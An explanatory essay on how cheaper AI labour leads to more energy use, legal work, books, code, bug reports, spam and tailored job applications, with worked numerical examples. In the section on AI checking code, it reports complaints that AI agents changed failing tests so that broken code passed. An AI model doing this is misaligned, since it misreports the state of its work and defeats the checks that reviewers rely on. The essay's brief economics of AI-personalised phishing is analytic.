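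Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that efficiency gains will no longer hold electricity use down. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres did 550 percent more computing with only about 6 percent more electricity. In their account, efficiency held electricity use down because demand eventually levelled off, as people can watch only so much video. They argue that reasoning AI has no such limit because more computing keeps producing better answers, so developers will put any saving into longer reasoning.

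In the earlier period, which Wiesner and colleagues offer as the stable one, electricity per unit of computing fell by about 84 percent. Total use would have fallen by the same percentage if the amount of computing had stayed constant, but it rose slightly. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computing, the rebound would have been 107 percent, a full Jevons paradox. But smartphones and video streaming surely caused much of that growth, and many people wanted them for reasons other than cheap computing. Anyone who sees a Jevons paradox in AI's current growth also has to separate the effect of efficiency from other causes.

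The claim that demand is limitless is based on how reasoning models work, and the evidence from OpenRouter supports it only for some uses. Customers strongly prefer more capable models for programming, which accounts for half of the tokens OpenRouter classifies, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no such preference for trivia. People also have little reason to pay for long reasoning on simple tasks such as translating a menu. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile, customers' tokens came from models well below the best available.

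He and colleagues consider energy use outside data centres. AI might help a factory use less energy per item, but the lower costs might lead it to make more items. If AI cuts energy per item by 20 percent, output must rise by 25 percent to cancel the saving. Their model estimates that full adoption in the United States would increase net energy use by 630 terawatt-hours a year, counting all kinds of energy, including petrol and gas. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. In the model, offices and shops save a little energy, while industry and transport use considerably more.

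These results depend heavily on He and colleagues' assumptions. In their model, demand responds several times more strongly in industry and transport than in commercial buildings. They took the range of responses from research on other technologies because no estimates for AI exist in these sectors. When they varied their assumptions, the results ranged from about 150 to 1,200 terawatt-hours. The model is useful for showing that the effect could be larger outside data centres than inside them, but it applies older research on rebound effects to AI and does not measure what AI has done.

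### Working time

In experiments in fields such as programming, customer service and legal review, AI shortened individual tasks by 10 to 55 percent, according to He and colleagues. Because those experiments timed a fixed task, they can't show whether people who finish early stop working, take on more work or do the same job more thoroughly.

The Anthropic survey gives a rough idea of the second possibility. Anthropic's engineers estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Suppose they complete 100 equal tasks with Claude, 27 of them new, and each takes half an hour instead of an hour. The 73 old tasks now take 36.5 hours instead of 73, an expected saving of 36.5 hours. The new tasks use 13.5 of the saved hours, a rebound of 37 percent.

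That leaves 23 hours saved, but not necessarily a shorter working week. A salaried engineer will probably spend much of that time on other work, including work that doesn't involve AI. An employer would count this as higher productivity, while an engineer who had hoped for a day off would see a rebound of 100 percent. To learn how much of the saved time becomes leisure, researchers would have to track total hours among comparable workers with and without AI, because timing individual tasks doesn't measure this.

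Energy savings can also lag behind time savings. He and colleagues point out that an office worker who finishes a report early doesn't turn off the building's heating.

### Lawyers and other professionals

In April 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, predicted that cheaper professional work would create more firms and more jobs in law, accounting and consulting. Angelo (2026) reports the prediction, along with reasons to doubt it, in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*. Chang makes the fullest case for the prediction as it applies to law.

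Chang expects lower costs to bring in clients who now go without a lawyer, and existing clients to ask for more. A company that has lawyers review only its largest contracts might have them review every contract. Standards should also rise, because clients and courts will expect more thorough searches once AI makes them cheap. Lawyers will also have new tasks, such as checking AI's work for invented facts. Finally, Chang suggests that cheap compliance could lead to more regulation, since lawmakers who no longer worry about the cost of paperwork may demand more of it.

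Chang's most concrete example is a legal aid clinic with a fixed budget. If AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80 percent, the clinic can represent five tenants for the price of one. This would greatly benefit the tenants, but the clinic's spending stays the same, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and the rebound in paid work is 100 percent. The amount of work for lawyers doesn't change. It would increase, as Chang predicts, only if someone gave the clinic more money.

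The same example shows where demand might run out. Chang reports that clinics funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for legal aid, turn away 49 percent of nearly two million requests a year. Doubling their capacity would let them serve almost everyone who now asks. With five times the capacity, they could serve about two and a half times the current number of requests, so they would be partly idle unless many more people came forward. Many probably would, since people who expect a refusal don't bother to ask, but nobody has measured this latent demand.

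The price clients pay may fall less than the time lawyers spend. Chang notes that most firms still bill by the hour and expects lawyers who get more done in an hour to charge more for it. If a lawyer does ten hours' work in one but charges five times as much for that hour, the client's bill falls by half instead of 90 percent. That is good for the lawyer's income but weakens the argument that low prices will bring in new clients.

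The rest of Chang's evidence is historical. Computerised legal research, introduced in 1973, led lawyers to search more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors made documents longer. Software for searching electronic evidence created a new legal specialty and a large industry. This makes a rebound in legal work plausible, but Chang estimates no elasticities, and the volume of electronic evidence would have grown even if searching it had stayed expensive.

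Both sides often cite bank tellers. Chang cites figures showing that cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent because each was cheaper to run. Together, those changes imply about 7 percent fewer tellers. The number of branches would have had to rise by 54 percent to keep teller employment level. To show that teller employment grew, Chang uses a separate figure, a gain of 123,440 jobs between 1999 and 2009. Angelo counters that cash machines did not expand teller employment in the long run, and adds that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry as a whole grew.

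Angelo also identifies the central uncertainty, which is whether cheaper legal memos and financial models will serve unmet demand or just let fewer people do the existing work. A large company probably already gets about as much legal advice as it wants on a merger, while a tenant facing eviction often gets none. On this view, Chang is most likely to be right about poor clients, and Slok's prediction for consulting and finance is weaker because most clients in those fields could already afford the services.

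More legal work may not mean more work for lawyers. If AI drafts and checks most of the additional documents, their number could grow tenfold while lawyers' hours fall. Employment figures so far are mixed. Angelo cites the investment company Vanguard's finding that jobs and wages grew faster in the hundred or so occupations most exposed to AI than elsewhere. Angelo also cites Stanford research showing a 13 percent fall since 2022 in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Neither figure isolates the effect of lower prices. For now, the case for a "Jevons paradox" in professional jobs rests on analogy and a few suggestive precedents.

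### More books, and worse ones on average

Book publishing offers a more direct measurement because Amazon lists every new title. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. NBER's summary of the study, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, reports a rise from about 120,000 e-books a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Growth had begun before ChatGPT appeared but sped up afterwards. FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes growth on this scale but would not share its own figures. It also reports that Reimers and Waldfogel had expected romance to attract the most AI writing but found that nonfiction did.

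Reimers and Waldfogel used software that detects AI writing and found it in more than half of the books released in 2025. These books got fewer ratings and sold less well than the rest, and their growing share accounts for the fall in average quality. Most of the gap arises because writers who use AI tend to be ones whose books attract fewer readers anyway. Writers who were active before AI now publish more books in total, including as many without AI as before.

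The tripling strongly suggests that many people wanted to publish a book but found it too much work. It can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because nobody knows how far the full cost of writing a book has fallen. Assuming the fall in cost caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 0.5 if the cost fell by 90 percent and about 1.6 if it halved.

A fall in average quality doesn't necessarily leave readers worse off, because they can choose which books to read. Suppose publishers used to release 100,000 books a month, of which 100 were excellent, and AI adds another 200,000, of which only 20 are excellent. The share of excellent books falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, but their number rises from 100 to 120. *The Economics of Book Slop*, from the podcast Justified Posteriors, compares this to taking more shots on goal. A reader with reliable reviews can ignore the rest and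 has 20 more excellent books to choose from. A reader who picks at random must go through two and a half times as many books, on average, to find an excellent one.

The additional books worth reading seem to be modest successes more than great ones. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of modestly used books rose. They estimated readers' gains with a model of how people choose between books, fitted to the Amazon data. In one version of the paper, they estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7 percent in 2025. In another, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain only as modest. Either way, the overall gain to readers is small for a tripling of supply, and authors whose books are now harder to notice could still have lost.

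The gain also depends on someone sorting the good books from the bad. Ratings come from readers who try a new title before anyone else has vouched for it, and those readers have no more time to read than they had in 2022. If they write as many ratings as before and spread them evenly over three times as many books, each book gets a third as many, and a good book by an unknown author takes longer to stand out.

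## Why more AI-written code strains the people who check it

A software team can't ignore proposed changes to its program the way readers can ignore most new books. One bad change can crash the program or let an attacker in, so on most teams another developer reads each change before it is added. AI has made code far easier to write, but it has so far done much less to speed up that reading.

### From a line of code to a release

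Programmers usually work on their own copy of a project's files. When they finish a small set of related changes, they save it with a short description as a commit, which they can later undo as a unit. Once the commits add up to something useful, such as a new feature, they open a pull request, asking the team to add the changes to the main version. Other developers then review the pull request by reading the code, asking for corrections, and accepting or rejecting it. From time to time the team packages the main version as a release, a numbered version that users can install.

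In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much AI tools raise output at each step. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, and combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool.

AI coding tools have come in three generations. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, which spread in 2025, edit many files at once while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a finished pull request.

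Developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. For each pair, they compared how much output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

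They also applied the method to two tools without AI. GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23 percent after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. A burst of activity around adoption can therefore explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase from supervised agents.

The table shows output per developer as a multiple of the level without AI tools, with each column adding a newer generation.

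| Output | Autocomplete | Plus supervised agents | Plus autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 10.7 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 | no separate estimate |

With all three generations, developers wrote about 17 times as much code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Agents write wordier code than people do, which inflates the first figure, but the gain also shrinks between commits and releases. The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had recently published a release, and the increase was 29 percent among users of Claude Code but close to zero among users of two other agents.

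These multiples probably overstate the growth in total code. They add together effects measured on different people, and they average each developer's percentage change, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time one. The least active developers gained the most, which raises the average more than the total. For example, if one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent but the total rises by only 11 percent.

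Even so, going by these averages, reviewers receive two and a half times as many pull requests, and each contains about seven times as many lines.

### How much extra code is worth without extra review

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with new human effort. The central number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and is different from the price elasticity used so far. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At high values, a team could make up for missing review by writing more code.

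Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case. They also estimate that a small increase of 1 percent in the output of one step raises the output of the next by about 0.75 percent. If the amount of human effort stays the same, the two numbers give this formula, where both quantities are multiples of their earlier levels:

output of the next step = (0.75 × output of this step^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

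In the model, doubling the output of one step raises the output of the next by 43 percent. Increasing it tenfold, or even without limit, raises the next by 59 percent, because by then only human effort limits the next step. The model has five such steps between lines of code and releases. Applying the formula five times shows that even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

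Demirer and colleagues call these estimates suggestive. They fitted both numbers to autocomplete alone, which helps only with the first step, and assumed that every later step works the same way. Agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from the code they wrote, though for autonomous agents this was true only of pull requests. This is probably because agents also do some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes on more steps.

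### New apps that hardly anyone uses

They also measured the release and use of new software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's app store recovered modestly after a long decline. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of these stores.

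Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish something without properly testing or improving it. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have no more time to discover and try them, so new apps compete for attention much as cars compete for road space. The data don't show which explanation is right. Use may also still catch up, since the data cover barely a year after agents became common.

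On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that users did not find apps better suited to their tastes. That seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 100 to 200 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 21 to 28. Some users may have switched to apps that suit them better, which would not change total use.

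An unused app costs other people little. The people who check code and reports bear a larger cost, which release counts don't measure.

### False reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A fault in curl could therefore affect almost everyone, and a security team of seven handles the reports.

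From 2019, curl paid a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who found a real vulnerability. It received its first 477 reports over five and a half years. About 15 percent described real vulnerabilities, 19 percent described ordinary bugs, and 65 percent described neither. Stenberg didn't much mind the bad ones at the time, since the worst took only a few minutes to reject. Long, well-argued false reports were a bigger problem because someone had to investigate them.

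AI then made it easy for anyone to write a long, well-argued false report. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5 percent in 2025 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). In one week that December, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne, the website that ran the programme, and none was confirmed (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*). Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid over $100,000 for 87 real vulnerabilities.

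Stenberg suspected the bounties attracted people who hoped to get lucky. They can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable increase. He considered charging a fee for each report but decided it would be complicated to run and would deter some people with real findings.

### Better reports and more work

The share of false reports fell, but the work increased. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI and most of high quality. The share that were real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent. About 43 percent more described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60 percent of reports pointed to a real fault, compared with about 35 percent before AI.

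Removing the reward may have helped, but better AI was probably the main cause. Stenberg asked other open-source developers, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and Linux, said they were seeing the same trend. Curl's decision to stop paying rewards can't explain the trend at those projects.

By May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes having to verify each report and judge its severity. If the vulnerability is real, he also writes a fix, works out when the fault first appeared and publishes a warning. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about them for the first time.

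The quality of reports and the time needed to check them can rise together. Suppose a team receives 20 reports a month, 3 of them valid, and spends three hours checking each, or 60 hours in total. AI improves, and the team now receives 60 reports a month, 48 of them valid. At three hours each, checking them takes 180 hours.

The valid share has risen from 15 to 80 percent, and the time spent per real fault has fallen from 20 hours to less than 4, so both quality and efficiency have improved. But a team with only 100 hours a month would have had 40 to spare before and would now fall another 80 behind every month. The difference is larger when repairs are included. If each real fault takes another three hours to fix, the monthly total rises from 69 hours to 324.

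Three hours per report is a cautious figure. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl.

The false reports of 2025 were a per-use harm, which shrank as AI improved. The load in 2026 is a volume harm. In the example, 255 more hours of work give users 45 more repairs. That is probably worthwhile for software on billions of devices, but the extra work falls on the maintainers rather than on the users who benefit.

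### What curl did next

In July 2026 the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes in a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and used the time to rest and review pull requests that had been waiting. Paying customers still got support. Stenberg had thought the pause might prompt other companies to buy support contracts, but none did. He considered the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But other security teams he belongs to, which took no break, saw little slowdown in reports.

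The relief did not last. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and from 26 October curl required people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities publicly. Stenberg didn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share the work. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit minor vulnerabilities.

In November, the curl team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Curl had asked to join the service. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, found that 36 were ordinary bugs, and found no real problem in the other 4. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

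It is unclear how much these extra repairs are worth. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would in practice. In several recent posts he argues for treating more of these findings as ordinary bugs, which saves the work of issuing a formal warning.

But ignoring AI reports would be dangerous. The October release also fixed a serious fault that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's scanner. Attackers can use similar tools, so they may find faults that the team leaves unfixed.

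The surge in reports could also end by itself, because a program contains a limited number of faults, whereas traffic can keep growing for as long as people want to travel. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that reports will level off within a few years, as happened after programmers began testing software with large amounts of random input. He is unsure, because the tools keep improving and every change to curl can add new faults. The surge showed no sign of ending by November, when Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about twelve per year before AI.

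### The same bug, many times over

The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have had a similar experience on a larger scale. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the Linux security mailing list, is quoted in Willison (2026) as saying that the list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, with AI slop (low-quality AI output) accounting for the increase. In early 2026 it reached five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

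Tarreau also said that different people were reporting the same bug every day, which was new. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of these duplicates. People were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed weeks ago. According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most reports sent to the security team were about ordinary bugs and did not belong there.

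Duplicate bug reports are probably the clearest case in software of harm caused by volume alone. If ten researchers run the same AI tool and each reports the same five bugs, the maintainers receive 50 accurate reports but learn about only five bugs. Each report would have been useful on its own, and 45 of them waste the maintainers' time only because someone else reported the same bug, which the researchers had no way of knowing.

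They had no way of knowing because the list is private, so that attackers can't read about a bug before it is fixed. According to the documentation, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Secrecy then gives less protection, because an attacker with the same tools could find the bug too. Linux responded by making such reports public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, which lets the next researcher check whether a bug is already known. Torvalds also asked people to send a fix with each report, which gives the maintainers something useful and takes some effort to prepare.

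### Reviewers as a shared pasture

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes these problems as a tragedy of the commons. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 account, each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding another animal, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. In software, the shared resources are reviewers' time, trust between developers, and the quality of shared code and documentation. A developer who submits barely checked AI code gets credit for the contribution, while the reviewer has to spend time catching its mistakes.

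Their evidence comes from a companion study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), of 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A developer complained of being the first person to look at the code they were reviewing. Some companies require developers to use AI and count pull requests to measure output, which rewards developers for giving reviewers more to check.

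The posts are good evidence of what the burden is like but weak evidence of how common it is. Baltes and colleagues searched for discussions containing "AI slop", a phrase people rarely use approvingly, and left out one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They also collected the posts in September 2025, before the reports at curl and Linux improved. But they do consider those later cases, and conclude that checking still takes more effort than writing, whatever the quality.

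The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because maintainers can stop accepting submissions. Curl did this in July, and a month of rest restored its maintainers' energy much faster than a pasture grows back. A long pause is harder because the faults stay in the software. Maintainers who burn out and leave may also never come back.

Baltes and colleagues propose protecting the commons with ideas from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed to share pastures and fisheries for generations. They suggest that teams measure review time and later defects instead of counting pull requests, and that people who repeatedly submit poor work lose the right to add code. Such penalties suit the false reports of 2025 but are of little use against the accurate reports of 2026, because the people who submit those have done nothing wrong.

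Baltes and colleagues also cite *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann, on a more gradual danger. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system and using the result with little attention to the code. Koren and colleagues argue that this threatens open source by weakening maintainers' incentives to keep going. If they are right, AI could add to the work of maintaining open source while reducing the number of people willing to do it.

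Curl's finances show how weak those incentives already are. Stenberg can work on curl full time because some companies buy support contracts, but most companies that depend on it pay nothing. In *The pressure*, he says that more funding would let the project hire developers to share the work, but that he doesn't expect to get it.

### Could AI do the checking?

Software already does some of the checking, and AI may soon review code as cheaply as it writes it. Curl runs about 200 automatic checks on each pull request before a person looks at it, and Stenberg credits them with sparing the project the flood of bad pull requests that others have seen. The team also uses four AI tools to examine its own code, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In principle, this leaves fewer faults for outsiders to report, but outsiders run many different tools and have so far kept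 finding more.

AI has also made reports easier to check. Most now come with a small program that triggers the fault, which a maintainer can run to see whether the problem is real. Writing such a program used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work.

Deciding how much a fault matters has been harder to automate than finding it. Of the 45 vulnerabilities a scanner reported to curl, 41 were real problems, but the team accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for them. The scanner also suggested repairs, a few of them nearly perfect, but more often a person had to write the repair. In one case, following the scanner's advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Even at one such error in 45 reports, a careful team would still want a person to check.

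Letting AI write both the code and the tests carries a related risk, because an automatic check is useful only if the system being checked can't rewrite it. Baltes and colleagues report complaints that when code failed a test, AI agents changed the test so that the broken code passed.

Suppose AI overcomes all of this and cuts the human time per report from three hours to one. The 60 reports in the earlier example would then take 60 hours, the same as the original 20 took at three hours each. How long the relief lasts depends on how fast the number of reports grows. At curl, it grew four- to fivefold in about two years. At that pace, growth would cancel out a threefold saving in about a year and a half.

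The relief would last if AI could take over the remaining human work entirely, and it is improving fast enough that this may happen for some projects. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, a fully automated step no longer limits output, and the limit moves to the next step that still needs people. Two recent copies of curl suggest that this step might be maintenance. In autumn 2026, AI agents took a little over three weeks to translate curl's 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents some common security faults. The makers of one copy put its cost at $8,600. Stenberg notes that during the same weeks curl's own developers made more than 200 repairs that neither copy had, and he asked whether the copies would keep up.

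## Spam and job applications when sending costs nothing

People who report a bug to curl usually want someone to fix it. Advertisers and job applicants want the recipient to choose them. If a message costs little enough, it pays to send it even when nearly everyone ignores it. The sender's rule is:

send if (chance of success × profit from a success) > cost of sending

Suppose each success brings a profit of $30 before sending costs. With illustrative sending costs, the rule gives the success rate at which each kind of message breaks even.

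| Message | Cost of sending | Lowest success rate that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Letter written by hand | $10 | 1 in 3 |
| Letter personalised by AI | $0.001 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Bulk email | $0.00001 | 1 in 3 million |

A firm with 5,000 names on its mailing list might have written by hand only to the dozen people who had asked about its products. With AI it can afford to send all 5,000 a personal letter, including people ten thousand times less likely to buy. The firm doesn't count the recipients' time when deciding whether to send a message, so sending it can be worthwhile for the firm even if that time is worth far more than the message earns.

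### How spam pays

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

Over 26 days, almost 350 million spam emails produced 28 sales, or one per 12.5 million emails, worth $2,731.88 in total. Companies that delivered spam for a fee charged a little under $80 per million emails, and online pharmacies typically paid about half of each sale to whoever brought in the customer. At those rates, a spammer would have spent more than $25,000 to earn about $1,400. The campaign could have made a profit only if delivery cost less than $4 per million emails.

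Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues concluded that its operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paying for little beyond the work of a few programmers. They estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $3.5 million a year, but warned against applying their figures to other spam. If the margin was as thin as they thought, even a small increase in the cost of sending could have made this campaign unprofitable.

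Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost other people about $100. The true ratio was probably higher, since the cost estimate leaves out every country but the United States.

The ratio can be this lopsided because each email brings in so little. Someone who earns $20 an hour and takes two seconds to delete an email loses about one cent's worth of time. The average Storm email brought in less than a thousandth of a cent.

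### Filters and AI-written spam

Rao and Reiley add that the cost of spam would have been much higher if firms had not invested in blocking it. A filter lowers the chance that an email succeeds, which affects the sender's decision in the same way as a higher cost of sending.

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 spam emails, and sending a million costs $10, as in the table. A campaign that used to make one sale per 100,000 emails now makes one per 10 million, so the spammer spends $100 to earn $30 and stops. A stronger campaign that used to make one sale per 10,000 emails now makes one per million. It is still profitable, but the spammer must send a hundred times as many emails to sell as much as before.

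Filtering eliminates weak spam campaigns and gives the spammers behind stronger ones a reason to send more. Kanich and colleagues report that filters pushed spammers to send more, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. Popular email services kept nearly all of the Storm botnet's emails out of people's inboxes, so most people saw little spam despite the volume sent.

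Filters could do this partly because bulk sending is easy to spot. Of the Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a widely used blacklist of spam sources. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest were listed after a median of an hour and a half.

*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports a study that attributed 51 percent of spam in April 2025 to AI. The figure was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get money. The researchers examined emails that the security company Barracuda had already identified as malicious, so these figures measure how often criminals use AI to write their emails, not how many emails they send.

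The attackers mainly used AI to correct mistakes and test different versions of a message. Their tactics, such as pressing the reader to act quickly, stayed largely the same. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said effective defences still exist as long as the emails rely on text.

Writing was never a large part of the cost of bulk spam. If a spammer pays someone $50 to write an email and sends it to 100 million people, the writing costs 50 cents per million emails, and AI can save no more than that. AI saves far more when every recipient gets a different text.

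Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested how much personalisation helps phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They sent the emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Of the recipients, 3.9 percent clicked in generic emails, 10.0 percent in emails personalised by AI, and 24.2 percent in emails personalised by hand. Personalising with AI cost about $0.03 per email. That is thirty times the cost assumed in the table, but a profit of $30 per success would still cover it at one success in a thousand.

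The extra 3 cents per email raises the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, so it is worth spending if a click is worth more than about 50 cents to the attacker. Personalising by hand adds another 14.2 points, but if it costs $10 per email, it beats the AI version only when a click is worth more than about $70. An attacker who expects to make $5 from each click therefore had no financial reason to personalise emails before AI, but now has reason to personalise all of them.

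Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda figures showing that personalised attacks make up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but are linked to 66 percent of data breaches. This suggests that the effort needed to personalise emails kept the most damaging kind of phishing rare.

Honest firms face the same calculation. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan cites a Californian cybersecurity company where AI cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, the cost per email falls from $10 to 50 cents. At a profit of $30 per sale, the company can write to anyone with at least a one in 60 chance of buying, instead of one in three.

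Filters are less suited to these emails because the emails come from a real company's own account, each one is worded differently, and some recipients are glad to get them. Requiring a payment or some computation for each email would discourage these senders as well as spammers.

### Effort as information

Many messages used to be convincing because they took effort. In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals something about the sender because it is harder, or less worthwhile, for some senders than for others. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, using education as his main example. In his account, a degree can help an employer identify able workers even if it taught them nothing useful, because degrees are harder for less able workers to earn.

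The sender's rule shows how a job application can become a signal. On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs, about one application in 170 led to an offer in early 2023. Suppose a job is worth $100 to the worker, beyond the time it takes, and a tailored letter takes ten minutes, which the worker values at $3.33. An application is worth 59 cents to a worker with average chances, so that worker won't write the letter. It is worth $5 to a well-suited worker with a one in 20 chance, who will write it. The employer can then take a tailored letter as a sign that the writer is well suited.

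If AI cuts the time to one minute, the letter costs 33 cents and both workers send one. The employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters, even if both letters are truthful and better written than before.

A good letter can also indicate ability if able workers need less effort to write one, perhaps because they understand the job better. Tailored letters showed interest too, since few people would write a hundred of them by hand. Narayanan cites the economist Judd Kessler's observation that a tailored cover letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". Employers learn little from receiving one but may still reject applicants who don't send one.

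### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Two research teams have used data from Freelancer.com to test whether this happened. Workers there apply by submitting a price and a short letter, and the site records how long they spend on each application.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs and used an AI model to score how closely each applicant's letter addressed the job. Before AI writing tools spread, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being chosen as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value these letters, because higher scores reflected more effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

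After AI writing tools spread, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored letter, and the letters' scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more effort scored lower.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the introduction of that tool more closely. In April 2023, without advance notice, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a cover letter from the job description. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023.

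Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description. Using the AI tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most, which made the letters more alike. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button.

Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5.2 percent. Because many workers with access rarely used the tool, the implied effect of using it is much larger, about 44 percent. They call this evidence only suggestive. It depends on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the result doesn't hold under modest departures from that assumption. Narayanan's list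 gives a gain of 51 percent, which comes from an earlier version of the study.

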